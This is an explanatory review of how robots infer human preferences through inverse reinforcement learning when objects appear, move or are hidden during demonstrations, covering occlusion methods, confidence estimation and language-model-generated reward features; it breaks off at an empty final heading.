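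The robot doesn't need a reason for every choice. When only a quarter of the comparisons had one, the strict version still scored 78 per cent in the first test. But all the reasons came from a program that knew the true cause of each preference. The researchers didn't test the method on a real robot or with real people, who may give vague or incomplete reasons. In the mug scene, the robot could learn from "because it stays away from the laptop" that the laptop mattered rather than the person, but not that the speaker also wants to protect a phone. Inferring that calls for broader knowledge of objects from language models.

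### Knowing what changed

Differences between scenes help the robot only if it has the right layout for each demonstration. Suppose the demonstrator minds only the laptop, with a penalty of 1 for passing it, and somebody moves the laptop from beside the person onto the detour. The demonstrator then takes the detour only 26.9 per cent of the time. If the robot's layout still shows the laptop beside the person, the robot predicts the same behaviour under both hypotheses, so it can't tell them apart.

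The robot's estimate of the costs also goes wrong. It would calculate from a detour rate of 26.9 per cent that a + b is −1, which would mean that the demonstrator likes carrying coffee past the laptop and the person. If half the demonstrations came from before the move, the overall detour rate would be 50 per cent, and the robot would conclude that the two costs cancel out or that the demonstrator minds neither. If the robot had the correct layouts, it would infer from the same demonstrations that only the laptop matters. Recording the layout correctly is harder when the laptop moves partway through a demonstration, because the robot also needs to know when the demonstrator noticed the move.

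## What does a change during a demonstration do to the inference?

If somebody puts a laptop on the table halfway through a demonstration, the demonstrator's options change, so no single list of alternatives applies to the whole demonstration.

### A laptop arrives halfway

A demonstrator is carrying the mug across the table in a straight line. Halfway across, somebody puts a laptop down beside the middle of the line, and the demonstrator swerves and stays well away from it for the rest of the trip. For a person who minds having the mug near the laptop, each half of the straight line has a penalty of 1 while the laptop is there. The robot has to infer whether this demonstrator minds.

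Suppose the robot stores one layout per demonstration and saves the final one. It then scores the demonstration as if the laptop had been there from the start. A full detour costs 0, the observed path costs 1 and the straight path costs 2. A person who minds the laptop would take the observed path with probability

exp(−1) / [exp(0) + exp(−1) + exp(−2)] = 0.245

A person who doesn't care about the laptop would take each of the three paths with probability 0.333, so the robot counts the swerve as evidence that the person doesn't care about it.

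The robot should compare the demonstrator's options from the moment the laptop arrives. The demonstrator can then swerve, which carries a penalty of 0, or continue straight, which carries a penalty of 1. A person who minds swerves with probability 0.731, and a person who doesn't mind swerves with probability 0.5. This comparison reverses the conclusion, as the table shows for a robot that starts from even odds.

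| Layout the robot uses | Probability of observed path if the person minds | If the person doesn't mind | Belief that the person minds, after one demonstration | After five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop present throughout | 0.245 | 0.333 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Laptop absent throughout | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Laptop present from its arrival | 0.731 | 0.500 | 0.59 | 0.87 |

Repeating the demonstration doesn't correct the error in the first row. If the robot fits a weight w to the laptop's penalty, the probability of the observed path is 1/(eʷ + 1 + e⁻ʷ). This is highest when w is zero, so the best fit is still indifference to the laptop.

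For a scene that changes at time t, the maximum-entropy formula becomes

p(τₜ | θ) = exp(R(τₜ)) / Σ exp(R(τ′ₜ))

where τₜ is the part of the path after t, and every alternative τ′ₜ starts from where the mug was at t. The earlier part of the path still counts, but the robot scores it against the table as it was then. In practice, a robot that samples alternatives for one fixed layout, as in Hwang and colleagues' experiments, would need a new sample after every change.

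### What the person knew, and when

The formula assumes that the laptop's arrival is a surprise, but the demonstrator may have expected it. Suppose a colleague walks towards the table with a laptop, and the demonstrator thinks there is an even chance that the colleague will put it down. An early detour costs 0.3 in extra distance. For a person who minds, carrying straight on costs 1 if the laptop is put down, so the expected cost is 0.5. That person takes the detour with probability 0.550, and a person who doesn't mind takes it with probability 0.426. If the colleague then walks on, the demonstrator has avoided a laptop that never reached the table. A robot that assumes the demonstrator expected an empty table predicts 0.426 whether or not the person minds, so it learns nothing about which is true from the detour.

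One way to include such expectations is to add the laptop's presence to the state and the chance that it will arrive to the transition dynamics. Maximum causal entropy IRL, a version of the method that models a policy instead of whole paths, can then compare the available actions at each step. But that chance has to be the demonstrator's own estimate, which the robot can't observe directly.

Reaction delay causes the opposite problem, because the demonstrator knows less than the robot. A camera may detect the laptop at once, while the person carries on for half a second before noticing it. Suppose that, for a person who minds, an immediate swerve has reward 0, a late swerve −0.5 and no swerve −1. If the robot starts the comparison when the laptop arrives, a late swerve has probability 0.307 for a person who minds and 0.333 for one who doesn't, so it is slight evidence of indifference. If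 the comparison starts when the person notices the laptop, the probabilities are 0.622 and 0.5, so the late swerve is evidence that the person minds.

The robot usually won't know the delay, but it can average over the possible delays. If the demonstrator is equally likely to notice the change at once or late, the two averages are 0.465 and 0.417, so the evidence still favors the right answer, but less strongly. Skipping a long interval after each change is riskier, because the interval may contain the whole swerve.

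When an object is present for only part of a demonstration, the feature that measures distance to it has to count only during that part. Suppose the laptop is on the table for three of ten recorded states. The demonstrator keeps the mug 50 cm away during those three and passes 20 cm from the empty spot during the other seven. The mug's average distance from that spot over the whole demonstration is 29 cm, and a robot that uses this average will infer that the demonstrator accepts a much smaller gap than they do.

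The person may also wait for the laptop's owner to take it and then carry the mug straight across. This path has the same shape as the path of someone who ignores laptops. Only the pause distinguishes the two, so the alternatives have to differ in timing as well as in shape.

### What the robot could not see

Sometimes the robot misses part of the demonstration, for example when somebody walks in front of the camera. Bogert, Doshi and colleagues have studied this problem, called IRL under occlusion, for more than a decade.

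In *Multi-Robot Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Occlusion with Interactions*, Bogert and Doshi (2014) had one robot watch from a doorway as two others patrolled a hallway. Much of the patrol was out of its sight, but the watcher had to learn the patrollers' rewards, predict their movements and slip past them. The method fits the rewards using only the places the watcher can see.

The experiment also tested how an unmodelled event affects the inference. When the patrollers met in a corridor, one might stop or step aside for the other, which interrupted its usual route. The researchers compared a learner that modelled these meetings with one that didn't, measuring how well the policies produced by the learned rewards predicted the patrollers' actions. The first learner's predictions improved as more of the hallway came into view. The second's got gradually worse, and with a full view they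 were no more accurate than with a tenth of the hallway visible. A laptop that arrives mid-demonstration could do the same harm if the robot treats the person's swerve around it as part of their normal behaviour.

After learning the patrollers' rewards, the watcher predicted their routes and added time to its own state. It could then penalize a place only at the moments when a patroller would see the watcher there. The same method would let a robot plan around a laptop that it expects somebody to move.

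Leaving out the hidden parts has a cost, because a feature that matters only in hidden places gets no weight. Bogert, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Expectation-Maximization for Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Hidden Data*, fill in the missing parts instead. If Y is the visible part of a demonstration and Z is one way to complete it, the total for feature k becomes

φ̂ₖ = Σ P(Z | Y; θ) φₖ(Y and Z together), summed over the possible completions Z

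and the learner averages this over the demonstrations. The probability of each completion depends on the weights θ, which are what the learner is trying to find. It therefore guesses the weights, calculates the expected feature totals, fits new weights to those totals and repeats until the weights settle. The procedure can settle on a poor answer, so the researchers ran it from several random starting points.

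One test of the new method used a person sorting 24 balls, half of them soft clay. The recording showed which ball went where but not how hard the person gripped it. A gentle grip takes longer on average, so the timing gave some evidence of the grip. Each method learned from one demonstration and then controlled a small robot arm. The arm damaged 11 balls with a method that ignored the hidden grip, 5 with an earlier method for occlusion, and none with the new method, which matched a learner that knew the grip. In a simulated chase through a partly forested area, the new method also worked when the hidden places changed from one demonstration to the next, which the other two couldn't handle.

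Later work relaxed other assumptions. *I2RL* (Arora, Doshi and Banerjee, 2021) updates the reward as demonstrations arrive. In patrolling experiments, it did better than a method that processes all the data at once. *Marginal MAP Estimation for Inverse RL under Occlusion with Observer Noise* (2021) handles noisy observations as well as missing ones.

Extra objects can also confuse the robot about what the demonstrator did. In *A Hierarchical Bayesian Model for Inverse RL in Partially-Controlled Environments*, Bogert and Doshi (2021) have the learner estimate whether each camera observation came from the demonstrator or from something else in view. In a simulated 5 × 5 grid, when the learner attributed every observation to the demonstrator, its error rose quickly with the number of other sources. When it could guess the source fairly reliably, it did nearly as well as with a perfect record,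 even with 13 other sources. However, the method needs a fixed list of these sources in advance, so it doesn't cover objects that appear unexpectedly.

In all this work, the robot lacks information about the demonstrator's states or actions. If the person can see a laptop that the robot can't, the robot instead lacks an input to the reward. Bogert and Doshi's 2014 paper excludes this case by requiring that both the expert and the learner can observe every feature.

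The same averaging over what is hidden could still help. Suppose the demonstrator swerves around a spot that the robot's arm is blocking from the camera, and the robot assigns a 20 per cent chance to a laptop being there. If it starts with even odds that the person minds laptops, the swerve raises that probability only to 0.52, compared with 0.59 if the robot could see the laptop. The swerve also raises the chance that a laptop is there from 20 to about 24 per cent. Because the robot has to split the evidence between these two unknowns, looking behind the arm would help more than watching further swerves.

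An object may also be hidden from the demonstrator but visible to the robot. If a cereal box blocks the person's view of a laptop, they may carry coffee right past the laptop, and the robot shouldn't infer that they don't care about keeping coffee away from it.

### A change of scene or a change of mind?

People can also change their preferences during a task. A demonstrator may carry the mug past a laptop, remember that the laptop holds unsaved work and then move the mug away from it. The mug's path looks the same as when the laptop arrives halfway through, but here the laptop was on the table from the start.

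*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Locally Consistent Reward Functions* offers a way to model a change during a demonstration. Its method divides each demonstration into segments, fits different rewards to different segments and learns how likely the demonstrator is to switch between rewards. The method outperformed a simpler version of the same approach on synthetic and real data.

This flexibility is a risk if the robot's record of the scene is wrong. Suppose the laptop did arrive halfway through the demonstration, but the robot recorded it as present throughout. The table compares three explanations, treating each half of the path as a separate choice between going straight and keeping away from the laptop.

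| Explanation | Probability of the path, wrong record | Probability of the path, correct record |
|---|---|---|
| The person always minds the laptop | 0.197 | 0.366 |
| The person never minds it | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| The person starts to mind halfway | 0.366 | 0.366 |

When the robot has the wrong record, a change of mind fits the demonstrations best. Five such demonstrations are 6.7 times as likely under a change of mind as under steady indifference, so the robot may infer a change even if it gives changes of mind a low prior probability. With the correct record, a steady preference fits just as well, and the robot has no reason to infer a change.

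Timing across several demonstrations can also distinguish the two explanations. If the laptop arrives at a different moment each time and the swerve always follows, the arrival is the more likely cause.

### When none of the explanations fits

All the inferences so far assume that the right explanation is among those the robot considers. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) examines what happens when it isn't, for example because the person cares about something that none of the robot's features measures. A standard learner still picks the weights that fit least badly.

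Their remedy uses β, the number that says how consistently people follow their own reward. Most methods fix β in advance. Bobu and colleagues estimate it together with the weights and call it situational confidence. In the maximum-entropy formula, β multiplies the reward of every path. The robot keeps a joint belief about θ and β and updates it after a demonstration x by Bayes' rule:

new belief in (θ, β) ∝ P(x | θ, β) × old belief in (θ, β)

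The length of θ has to be fixed, because doubling the weights has the same effect as doubling β.

Suppose a demonstration earns 2 less reward than the only alternative, whichever weights the robot considers. Its probability is 0.12 if β is 1 and 0.495 if β is 0.01, so the robot concludes that β is low. When β is low, the robot learns little about the weights. In the laptop example, a swerve multiplies the odds that the person minds by 1.46 when β is 1, but by only 1.005 when β is 0.01.

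In a test of this, twelve people each guided a robot arm as it carried a cup of coffee over a laptop, from a shelf to a table. The robot's model included three features: the efficiency of the motion, the cup's distance from the table and its distance from the laptop. The robot compared 19 sets of weights for these features and nine values of β between 0.01 and 100.

When the participants' goal was to keep the cup away from the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave high confidence in the correct weights. The other two came too close to the laptop. With all 12 combined, the robot still found the correct weights, but the most likely β was about 1, compared with about 100 for a single good demonstration.

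The participants then kept the cup away from their own bodies, a distance that none of the robot's features measured. As the researchers had hoped, the robot assigned low confidence to every set of weights. But when the participants repeated this from a different position, some of their paths also happened to stay away from the laptop. For one such path, the robot inferred with high confidence that the person cared about the laptop. Situational confidence therefore doesn't remove the earlier ambiguity of the laptop beside the person, because a wrong explanation that fits well still gets a high β.

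People also found one of the known features hard to demonstrate. Under the robot's formula, the best way to keep the cup close to the table was to lower it immediately, but most participants lowered it gradually. Individual demonstrations therefore looked inconsistent, although the robot identified the right weights from all twelve together. A low β may mean only that people move differently than the designer expected.

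These results test the inferred weights directly, without a policy. A separate study tested corrections, for which the full calculation is too slow. The robot instead estimates β from how efficiently the person pushed:

β̂ = k / [2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)]

Here u is the person's push, u* is the smallest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount, k is the number of dimensions of the push and λ is the penalty on effort. Pushing the arm straight down is an efficient way to bring a cup closer to the table. Twisting the arm to keep the cup upright may also lower the cup slightly, but inefficiently, so β̂ is low. The robot then scales its usual change to the weights by the estimated probability that the push was about a feature it knows.

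Twelve people corrected the robot in four tasks. When they corrected a feature missing from the robot's model, estimating β led to significantly less regret than keeping it fixed, and participants reported fewer unwanted changes. The robot with estimated β still never learned what the person wanted, but it did less damage to what it had already learned. When the model included the feature, the two methods performed about equally.

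A low β indicates that something is missing, but not what it is. The robot can only assign weights to features it has, and avoiding a phone, a person's body or a wet patch on the table could all produce the same low β. A fault in the model of the person could also produce it. Bobu and colleagues say their method can't distinguish a missing feature from a wrong assumption about how people behave, which would include an unmodelled reaction delay. An object missing from the scene record would have a similar effect.

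The experiments kept the objects in place and gave the robot their exact positions. In a changing scene, the timing of a drop in confidence could add useful information. If confidence is high until a phone appears and low from then on, the phone is a good candidate for the cause. To detect this, the robot would have to estimate β separately for each part of a demonstration, whereas Bobu and colleagues estimated it for whole demonstrations or single pushes. They left the case of people who change their minds to future work.

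### Learning about the new object

After a robot infers that the phone may matter, it still has to learn how. Bobu and colleagues later developed Feature Expansive Reward Learning, in which the person teaches the robot a new feature with several example motions. In *Learning from Physical Human Feedback*, Shek, Su and colleagues (2022) try to learn from a single correction by assuming the correction concerns particular objects.

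Object Preference Adaptation (OPA) changes a policy rather than learning a reward. A network calculates how each object pushes or pulls the robot's hand, then adds up these influences to choose a direction. All objects share the same network, but each has a few numbers that determine whether the robot approaches it, avoids it or copies its orientation. The network is trained on artificial examples and then frozen. When a person corrects the robot, only the objects' numbers change, and the update takes about a second.

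OPA treats a correction as a change from bad behaviour to good. It therefore ignores the path before the push and assumes the person cares about where the push ends, not the hand's route there. This suits a mid-task change better than treating the whole motion as a demonstration, because the inference doesn't have to account for what the robot was doing before the laptop arrived.

The researchers tested OPA on a robot arm that carried cans and had to learn to bring them close to an inspector at a readable angle. After one correction in one scene, the robot came close to the right position and angle in all five new scenes. Mehta and Losey's Unified method matched OPA in the original scene after ten corrections but did worse in the new ones, and Feature Expansive Reward Learning did poorly in both when given two minutes to adapt. A linear method that received exactly the right features in advance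 did best, so OPA's advantage applies when nobody knows the features beforehand. The robot was sometimes pulled so strongly toward the inspector that it failed to reach its goal, and the researchers added a separate planner to prevent this.

A phone that arrives mid-task could enter OPA's calculation immediately if the robot can detect it, tell it apart from other objects and measure its pose. New objects start at a value halfway between "attract" and "repel", so the robot would roughly ignore the phone and carry the coffee over it until somebody pushed the robot away. If the laptop is close to the phone, that push could also change the values learned for the laptop, and the robot couldn't tell from one correction which object the person had in mind. The experiments changed the scene only between runs, so they didn't test this case.

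Some changes alter how much a known object matters without adding a new one. If the person drinks the coffee halfway through a demonstration and then carries the empty mug over the laptop, neither the layout nor the preference has changed, but a robot that tracks only positions would see inconsistent behaviour. Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025), in *Context Matters*, address this with calibrated features. They replace each feature φᵢ with a learned version

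φ′ᵢ(φᵢ(s), s)

that depends on both the original feature and the rest of the state. With a full cup, the calibrated laptop distance changes as the cup moves closer. With an empty cup, it should be the same everywhere. The reward combines the calibrated features with weights that stay fixed when the context changes.

A person teaches the robot a calibrated feature by comparing two states and saying whether the robot respects that feature better in one of them, and if so, which. The person judges only that feature and ignores their other preferences, so the robot can reuse the answers when it learns a new reward.

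In simulation, the researchers tested three tasks in which a robot arm carried a block, a cup or a utensil. The context was the heat of a stove plus the block's weight, the cup's fullness or the utensil's sharpness. They measured pairwise win rates on ten held-out rewards, using single states instead of trajectories. The new method needed a tenth as many preference comparisons as the alternatives to reach the same accuracy, and was up to 15 per cent more accurate after five to ten comparisons. These counts exclude the 100 or 300 questions used earlier to teach the features, though the alternatives received the same number of training questions. The results are direct evidence about the reward, but the answers came from simulated people.

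Twelve real people then taught the robot how a utensil's sharpness and a stove's heat should affect the distance it keeps. They rated the calibrated features above the original ones after as few as 25 questions, and the ratings levelled off between 50 and 100 questions. For distance from a person, six people wanted much the same pattern, and the other six wanted five different ones.

The laptop, the stove and the person stayed in the same positions in every simulated state, so the experiments don't show how a calibrated feature would respond to an object that moves or appears. In principle, the context could include a number for whether an object is present, but the robot might not learn its effect exactly, since the learned features in the simulations sometimes still varied when the stove was off or the cup was empty.

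A phone is harder to handle because calibration can only reshape a feature the robot already has. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues suggest that language models could write the original features.

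## Can language models identify the objects that matter?

Coffee can ruin a phone as easily as a laptop, but a robot that has only watched people keep mugs away from laptops has no data about phones. Language models are trained on plenty of text about what water does to electronics, so a robot can query one when a new object appears instead of waiting for somebody to demonstrate what to do.

### Writing the missing feature

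Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations*, describe ALGAE, a method in which a language model adds features to the reward one at a time. ALGAE starts with a single feature, the distance to the goal, and then repeats these steps:

1. Fit the feature weights to the demonstrations with maximum-entropy IRL.
2. Find the best trajectory under the resulting reward.
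3. Compare it with a demonstration, and stop if the two are close enough.
4. Otherwise, give the language model both trajectories and a description of the scene, and ask for one feature that explains the difference.
5. Ask for code that computes the feature, and add it to the list.

In the mug scene, the first reward depends only on reaching the goal, so its best path may go straight over the laptop. If the demonstrator moved the mug around the laptop, the language model might propose the horizontal distance between the two as a feature. The demonstrations still determine the feature's weight, so the same feature can also work for a person who wants the mug close to the laptop.

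Peng and colleagues tested ALGAE on a simulated arm carrying a mug, running a separate experiment for each of four preferences. After learning the reward, they moved the objects. The table gives the ground-truth reward of the path that scored highest under each learned reward, scaled from 0 (worst path) to 1 (best path).

| Source of the reward | Distance to laptop | Distance to table | Mug orientation | Distance to person |
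|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALGAE | 0.93 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Language model proposes all the features at once | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Language model proposes features and weights | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| Network trained on the full state | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| Path chosen at random | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.38 |

The laptop and person columns are the most informative about relocation, because the mug's height above the table and its orientation don't depend on where the laptop or the person is. They also contain ALGAE's best and worst results. For the person, ALGAE only matched a language model that wrote the whole reward without comparing any trajectories. The network trained on the full state did about as well as a random choice. These scores measure the reward almost directly, because they don't depend on a trained policy, but each comes from only five test scenes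 and three random seeds.

The researchers also tested ALGAE on Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm. In one task, the robot had to keep a wet rag away from a textbook, which the researchers moved for the test. ALGAE outperformed the reward written entirely by a language model by a wider margin than in simulation. The room was cluttered, and the language model, when used alone, had included the robot's position relative to irrelevant objects in its reward. Comparing a demonstration with the robot's best path helped ALGAE exclude them.

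ALGAE would be hard to run when a phone appears mid-task. It learns about an object only when a demonstration differs from the robot's plan, so somebody would first have to demonstrate or correct the motion near the phone. The stopping test in step 3 would also be difficult, because Peng and colleagues compared the trajectories using the true features, which a home robot doesn't know. They suggest that a person could judge the robot's behaviour instead.

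### Using an instruction to mark what counts

A short instruction can clarify which object matters when demonstrations leave this ambiguous. For example, if a demonstrated path detours around a laptop beside a person, the instruction "stay away from the laptop" identifies the laptop as the reason for the detour. Masked IRL, Hwang and colleagues' method, uses such instructions during training.

A language model receives the instruction ℓ and a description of the 19 numbers in the state. It returns a mask m, a list of 19 ones and zeros in which mⱼ = 1 means that number j is relevant. For the laptop instruction, an accurate mask keeps the positions of the robot's hand and the laptop. The training procedure then adds random noise between 0 and 1 to one number at a time and measures how much the reward changes:

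L_mask(θ) = E[ Σₛ Σⱼ (1 − mⱼ) · |r(s⁽ʲ⁾ | ℓ) − r(s | ℓ)| ]

Here s is a recorded state, s⁽ʲ⁾ is the same state with noise in number j, and E averages over the demonstrations with their instructions and masks. The factor (1 − mⱼ) is zero for relevant numbers, so the loss penalises only sensitivity to irrelevant ones. The full training loss is

L_IRL(θ) + λ·L_mask(θ)

where L_IRL is the usual maximum-entropy loss and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

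Suppose a reward mistakenly depends on the person's position and changes by 0.3 for each unit that one coordinate moves. The noise averages 0.5, so this adds 0.15 to the mask loss for every recorded state. With λ at 10, the value in the simulated experiments, it adds 1.5 to the full loss. A reward based on the laptop fits the detours equally well without this penalty, so training favours it.

A simpler method is to replace the irrelevant numbers with zeros. But if the language model wrongly marks the laptop as irrelevant, zeroing deletes the laptop's position, while the mask loss only discourages the reward from using it. In Hwang and colleagues' simulations, zeroing worked poorly with masks from a language model, but Masked IRL still beat a baseline that received the instructions without masks. Its pairwise win rate was up to 15 per cent higher, and it needed up to 4.7 times fewer demonstrations.

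The researchers also used 1,200 demonstrations in which two experts guided a real arm by hand. They picked the test trajectory with the highest learned reward and calculated its regret. Average regret was 44.8 per cent lower than the baseline's with masks from a language model and 59.4 per cent lower with perfect masks. Errors in the language model's masks therefore reduced the possible improvement by about a quarter. All these measurements test the reward without a trained policy.

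People often give vaguer instructions, such as "stay away" or "table". When they do, Masked IRL gives a language model the demonstration and the shortest path between the same endpoints, and asks for a clearer instruction that explains the difference. The suggestions included the right meaning 76.4 per cent of the time. The next table shows how accurate the masks were. Precision is the share of numbers marked relevant that were relevant, and recall is the share of relevant numbers that the mask kept.

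| Instruction | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| Vague, then clarified | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| Vague | 0.53 | 0.91 |

Dropping a relevant number is worse than keeping an irrelevant one, because training then pushes the reward to ignore something the person cares about. With clear instructions, the masks never dropped a relevant number, but about a fifth of the numbers they kept were irrelevant. Clarifying a vague instruction removed many irrelevant numbers but didn't restore the missing relevant ones. GPT-4o produced the masks and GPT-5 produced the clarifications, so newer models may do better.

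The mask loss could help when an irrelevant object moves mid-task. If the instruction concerns only the person, training pushes the reward to stay the same wherever the laptop is, so the robot shouldn't react when somebody slides the laptop across the table. But the noise changes only one number at a time, and sliding a laptop usually changes two. Suppose the laptop was always at (0, 0) in training and the reward included the product of its two coordinates. Changing either coordinate alone would leave the product at zero, so the mask loss wouldn't detect the fault. Varied layouts in training make such a fault unlikely. A more basic limit is that the mask can't cover a phone, because none of the 19 numbers describes one.

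### Treating a phone like a laptop

GIFT, the method of Amin and colleagues, handles the phone by reusing what the robot has learned about laptops. The robot learns a reward once and keeps it fixed. A language model infers the person's intent, ω̂, by comparing the demonstrations with other motions in the same scenes, such as shortest paths. For the mug, the intent might be "keep liquids away from electronics that water can damage". A second query turns the intent into a yes-or-no question about objects, such as whether water would damage them. A third assigns each object in the new scene to a training object with the same role, or labels it a "distractor".

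In the paper's notation, K(s, s′ | ω̂) measures from 0 to 1 how similar a training state s and a new state s′ are, given the intent. The mapping picks the most similar training state,

f(s′) = argmax K(s, s′ | ω̂), over the training states s

and the robot scores a new trajectory τ′ by mapping each of its states and applying the old reward:

R̃(τ′) = R(f(τ′))

The mapping reclassifies objects but keeps continuous values such as the robot's pose. For example, it treats a phone as a laptop, so the phone gets the laptop's penalty, and it treats a pencil as a distractor.

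Amin and colleagues tested GIFT on four simulated tasks with more than 50 unseen objects. They used pairwise win rates to compare it with mappings based on how similar the objects look, how similar their descriptions are, and a language model's judgement when it isn't given the inferred intent. GIFT beat the best of these by 7 per cent when the robot carried a mug or swept items away from a spill, and by 20 per cent when it packed a backpack or filled a drawer.

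The errors show why intent helps. In one packing task, the training object was a paintbrush and the person wanted to pack art supplies. Measures of appearance and wording rated a toothbrush and a broomstick as similar to the paintbrush, but not modelling clay. Without the intent, the language model often classed relevant objects as distractors. On a real robot arm, GIFT correctly favoured packing the clay. These comparisons test the reward and the mapping together, without a trained policy.

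The researchers also bound the error that the mapping can introduce. They assume that the reward for a single state changes by at most L for each unit of dissimilarity, 1 − K. Then

|R̃(τ′) − R(τ′)| ≤ L · Σₜ [1 − K(f(s′ₜ), s′ₜ | ω̂)]

If L is 2 and each of ten states has a similarity of 0.95 to its match, the error is at most 1. If the similarity is 0.5, the limit rises to 10.

This guarantee is weaker than it may seem because it compares the mapped score with the score the learned reward would give the new scene directly, not with what the person wants. That direct score may be arbitrary for unfamiliar objects, which is why a mapping is used. In the experiments, the language model gave only yes-or-no judgements, so K was either 0 or 1. If the model wrongly matches a waterproof speaker to the laptop, K is 1 and the calculated bound is zero, even though the robot now avoids a harmless object.

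### What stayed fixed during each task

All three methods can cope with objects in new places, and GIFT can cope with new types of object, but the tests changed the scene only between trials.

| Method | What changed between trials | What stayed fixed during a trial |
|---|---|---|
| ALGAE | Goal or object positions | Positions of the laptop and the person |
| Masked IRL | Layout, start, goal and preference | Positions of the laptop, the person and the table |
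| GIFT | Types and positions of objects, start and goal | The set of objects and their descriptions |

For ALGAE, the table describes the experiments with the mug. The prompts in both ALGAE and Masked IRL described the object positions as fixed, which would be false if the laptop arrived halfway through a demonstration. Suppose somebody says "stay away", and the demonstrator starts to swerve only when the laptop appears. If the prompt gives the laptop's final position for the whole demonstration, the demonstrator seems to head towards the laptop at first, just as the shortest path does. The language model then has less evidence that the instruction was about the laptop. As with the maximum-entropy calculation, the comparison should start when the laptop arrives, with a new shortest path from the mug's position at that moment.

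GIFT's formula maps each state separately, so in principle the list of objects can change from one state to the next. But separate queries could give inconsistent answers. The phone might count as a laptop in one state and a distractor in the next. The robot could avoid this by keeping each object's role until new information arrives. GIFT also needs a symbolic description of every object, so a perception system must first identify what each object is.

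### When the reward doesn't need rewriting

Many changes don't require querying the language model again. A reward that sums penalties over the laptops' current positions still works when a laptop moves, arrives or leaves. Only an object whose role is unknown, such as the phone, requires a new judgement about what matters.

Lu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Objectives as Policies*, tested a fixed program of this kind. A vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, writes a cost program, in which lower scores are better. The program divides the task into stages, each with its own costs and a test for completion. The model revises the program after failures in simulation, and the program then stays fixed on the real robot. A controller tracks the objects and keeps replanning from their current positions. Before each real run, the researchers moved the objects away from their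 simulated positions. The robot succeeded in 17 of 20 runs after small moves and 15 of 20 after large ones. In three of the four tasks, most failures came from poor grasps, so they weren't evidence of a wrong cost.

The program could probably follow an object that moves during a run, although these tests didn't include this case. It can't return to an earlier stage, so if a person undoes a finished stage, the robot may carry on as if that stage were still complete.

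The choice of cost terms also limits what the language model can express. One term penalises any departure from a target distance, so with a target of 50 cm it penalises a mug 80 cm from the laptop as much as one 20 cm away. Another requires a minimum gap, but only in a chosen direction. Neither term alone can express a preference for at least half a metre in every direction.

FLORA, the method that Xu and colleagues tested on moved boxes, also uses a program to score tracked objects. A language model proposes candidate programs, and a numerical search adjusts the constants in each one. FLORA favours programs that identify the stages of five demonstrations and whose scores rise as the task progresses. The language model then proposes improvements to the best ones.

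To test whether the program itself helped, Xu and colleagues replaced it with a neural network that received the same tracked points. The network followed progress through successful demonstrations slightly better, but it was worse at ranking trajectories, with a rank correlation of 0.60 against the program's 0.80. After the researchers moved the objects, the gap narrowed, with correlations of 0.52 for the network and 0.57 for the program.

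The demonstrations still had to cover a wide range of positions. On a lever-pulling task, the correlation after such a move was 0.92 when the demonstrations covered the full range and 0.17 when they covered an eighth of it. Both experiments test the reward directly, but FLORA's reward measures progress on a task rather than a person's preference about how to do it.

FLORA would respond awkwardly if somebody undid the robot's work. At each step, the robot receives

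R′ = R + [γφ(s′) − φ(s)] + [γΨ(m′) − Ψ(m)]

where R is 1 for success and 0 otherwise, φ is the program's estimate of progress, m is the highest milestone reached so far, and Ψ is the total bonus for the milestones up to m. If a person closes a half-open box, φ falls and the robot gets a penalty for something it didn't do. The milestone m never falls, so the robot earns no new bonus for opening the box again. Xu and colleagues describe a similar problem when a peg jams and the robot has to pull it back before trying again. In theory, the added terms don't change which policy is best, so the main cost is likely to be slower learning of how to recover. Rewriting the program mid-task isn't practical, because finding one takes between one and eight hours.

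### Rewriting the reward as the scene changes

Other systems write a new reward several times during a task. *A Real-to-Sim-to-Real Approach to Robotic Manipulation* (Patel, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes IKER, which takes a new photograph before each step and marks numbered points on the objects. A vision-language model receives the image, the instruction, and the earlier images and rewards, then writes code that sets target positions for the points. The system trains a policy in simulation to move the points to those positions, and the robot then carries out the step.

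In one test, a real robot had to push a box aside and then place two shoes on a rack. It completed the first step in 8 of 10 attempts, the second in 5 and the third in 4. VoxPoser, an earlier method without feedback between steps, completed the same steps in 5, 1 and 0 attempts. In a separate demonstration, a person interrupted the robot while it was placing a shoe, and the robot picked the shoe up again and finished the task.

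Patel and colleagues trained some policies in simulation with targets chosen by people and others with targets chosen by the language model. The people's targets raised the success rate by about 16 to 22 percentage points on three of the four tasks and made almost no difference on the fourth. The training method was the same, so the gap mostly reflects the quality of the generated rewards rather than faults in the policy.

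IKER can respond to a change between steps, but training a policy for each new reward takes about five minutes. It also calculates the target positions before training, so if someone moves the rack while the robot is carrying a shoe, the target stays at the rack's old position until the next photograph.

A planner that uses the reward directly doesn't need retraining when the reward changes. In *CoRAL* (Cicek, Er and Oguz, 2026), a language model writes the cost function for a planner that makes about ten new plans a second. The language model can revise the cost function about once a second, and the planner uses the old version until the new one is ready. Across six simulated tasks, CoRAL succeeded in 50 of 60 attempts, compared with 25 of 60 without revisions. The revisions also corrected estimates of the objects' mass and friction, so this gain doesn't come entirely from better cost functions.

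CoRAL revises its plan after repeated failures. This works when the robot drops a box, but carrying coffee over a phone without spilling any wouldn't count as a failure. The system would need a separate check for new objects that might matter.

Errors in the generated costs can also create new risks. Cicek and colleagues report that the language model sometimes gave one term a thousand times the weight of another, so the planner effectively ignored the smaller one. In the mug scene, a large enough weight on reaching the person quickly would cancel the benefit of recognising the phone. Cicek and colleagues reduced the problem by prompting the model to justify its weights and keep them within a similar range.

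Accurate object tracking mattered even more. When CoRAL relied on a vision-language model to estimate the objects' positions, it failed all 60 attempts. On the hardest task, giving it exact positions raised success from 5 to 7 out of 10, while giving it exact mass and friction made no difference. Even if a language model correctly identifies a phone as important, the robot still needs a reliable measurement of the phone's position.

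### Asking in time

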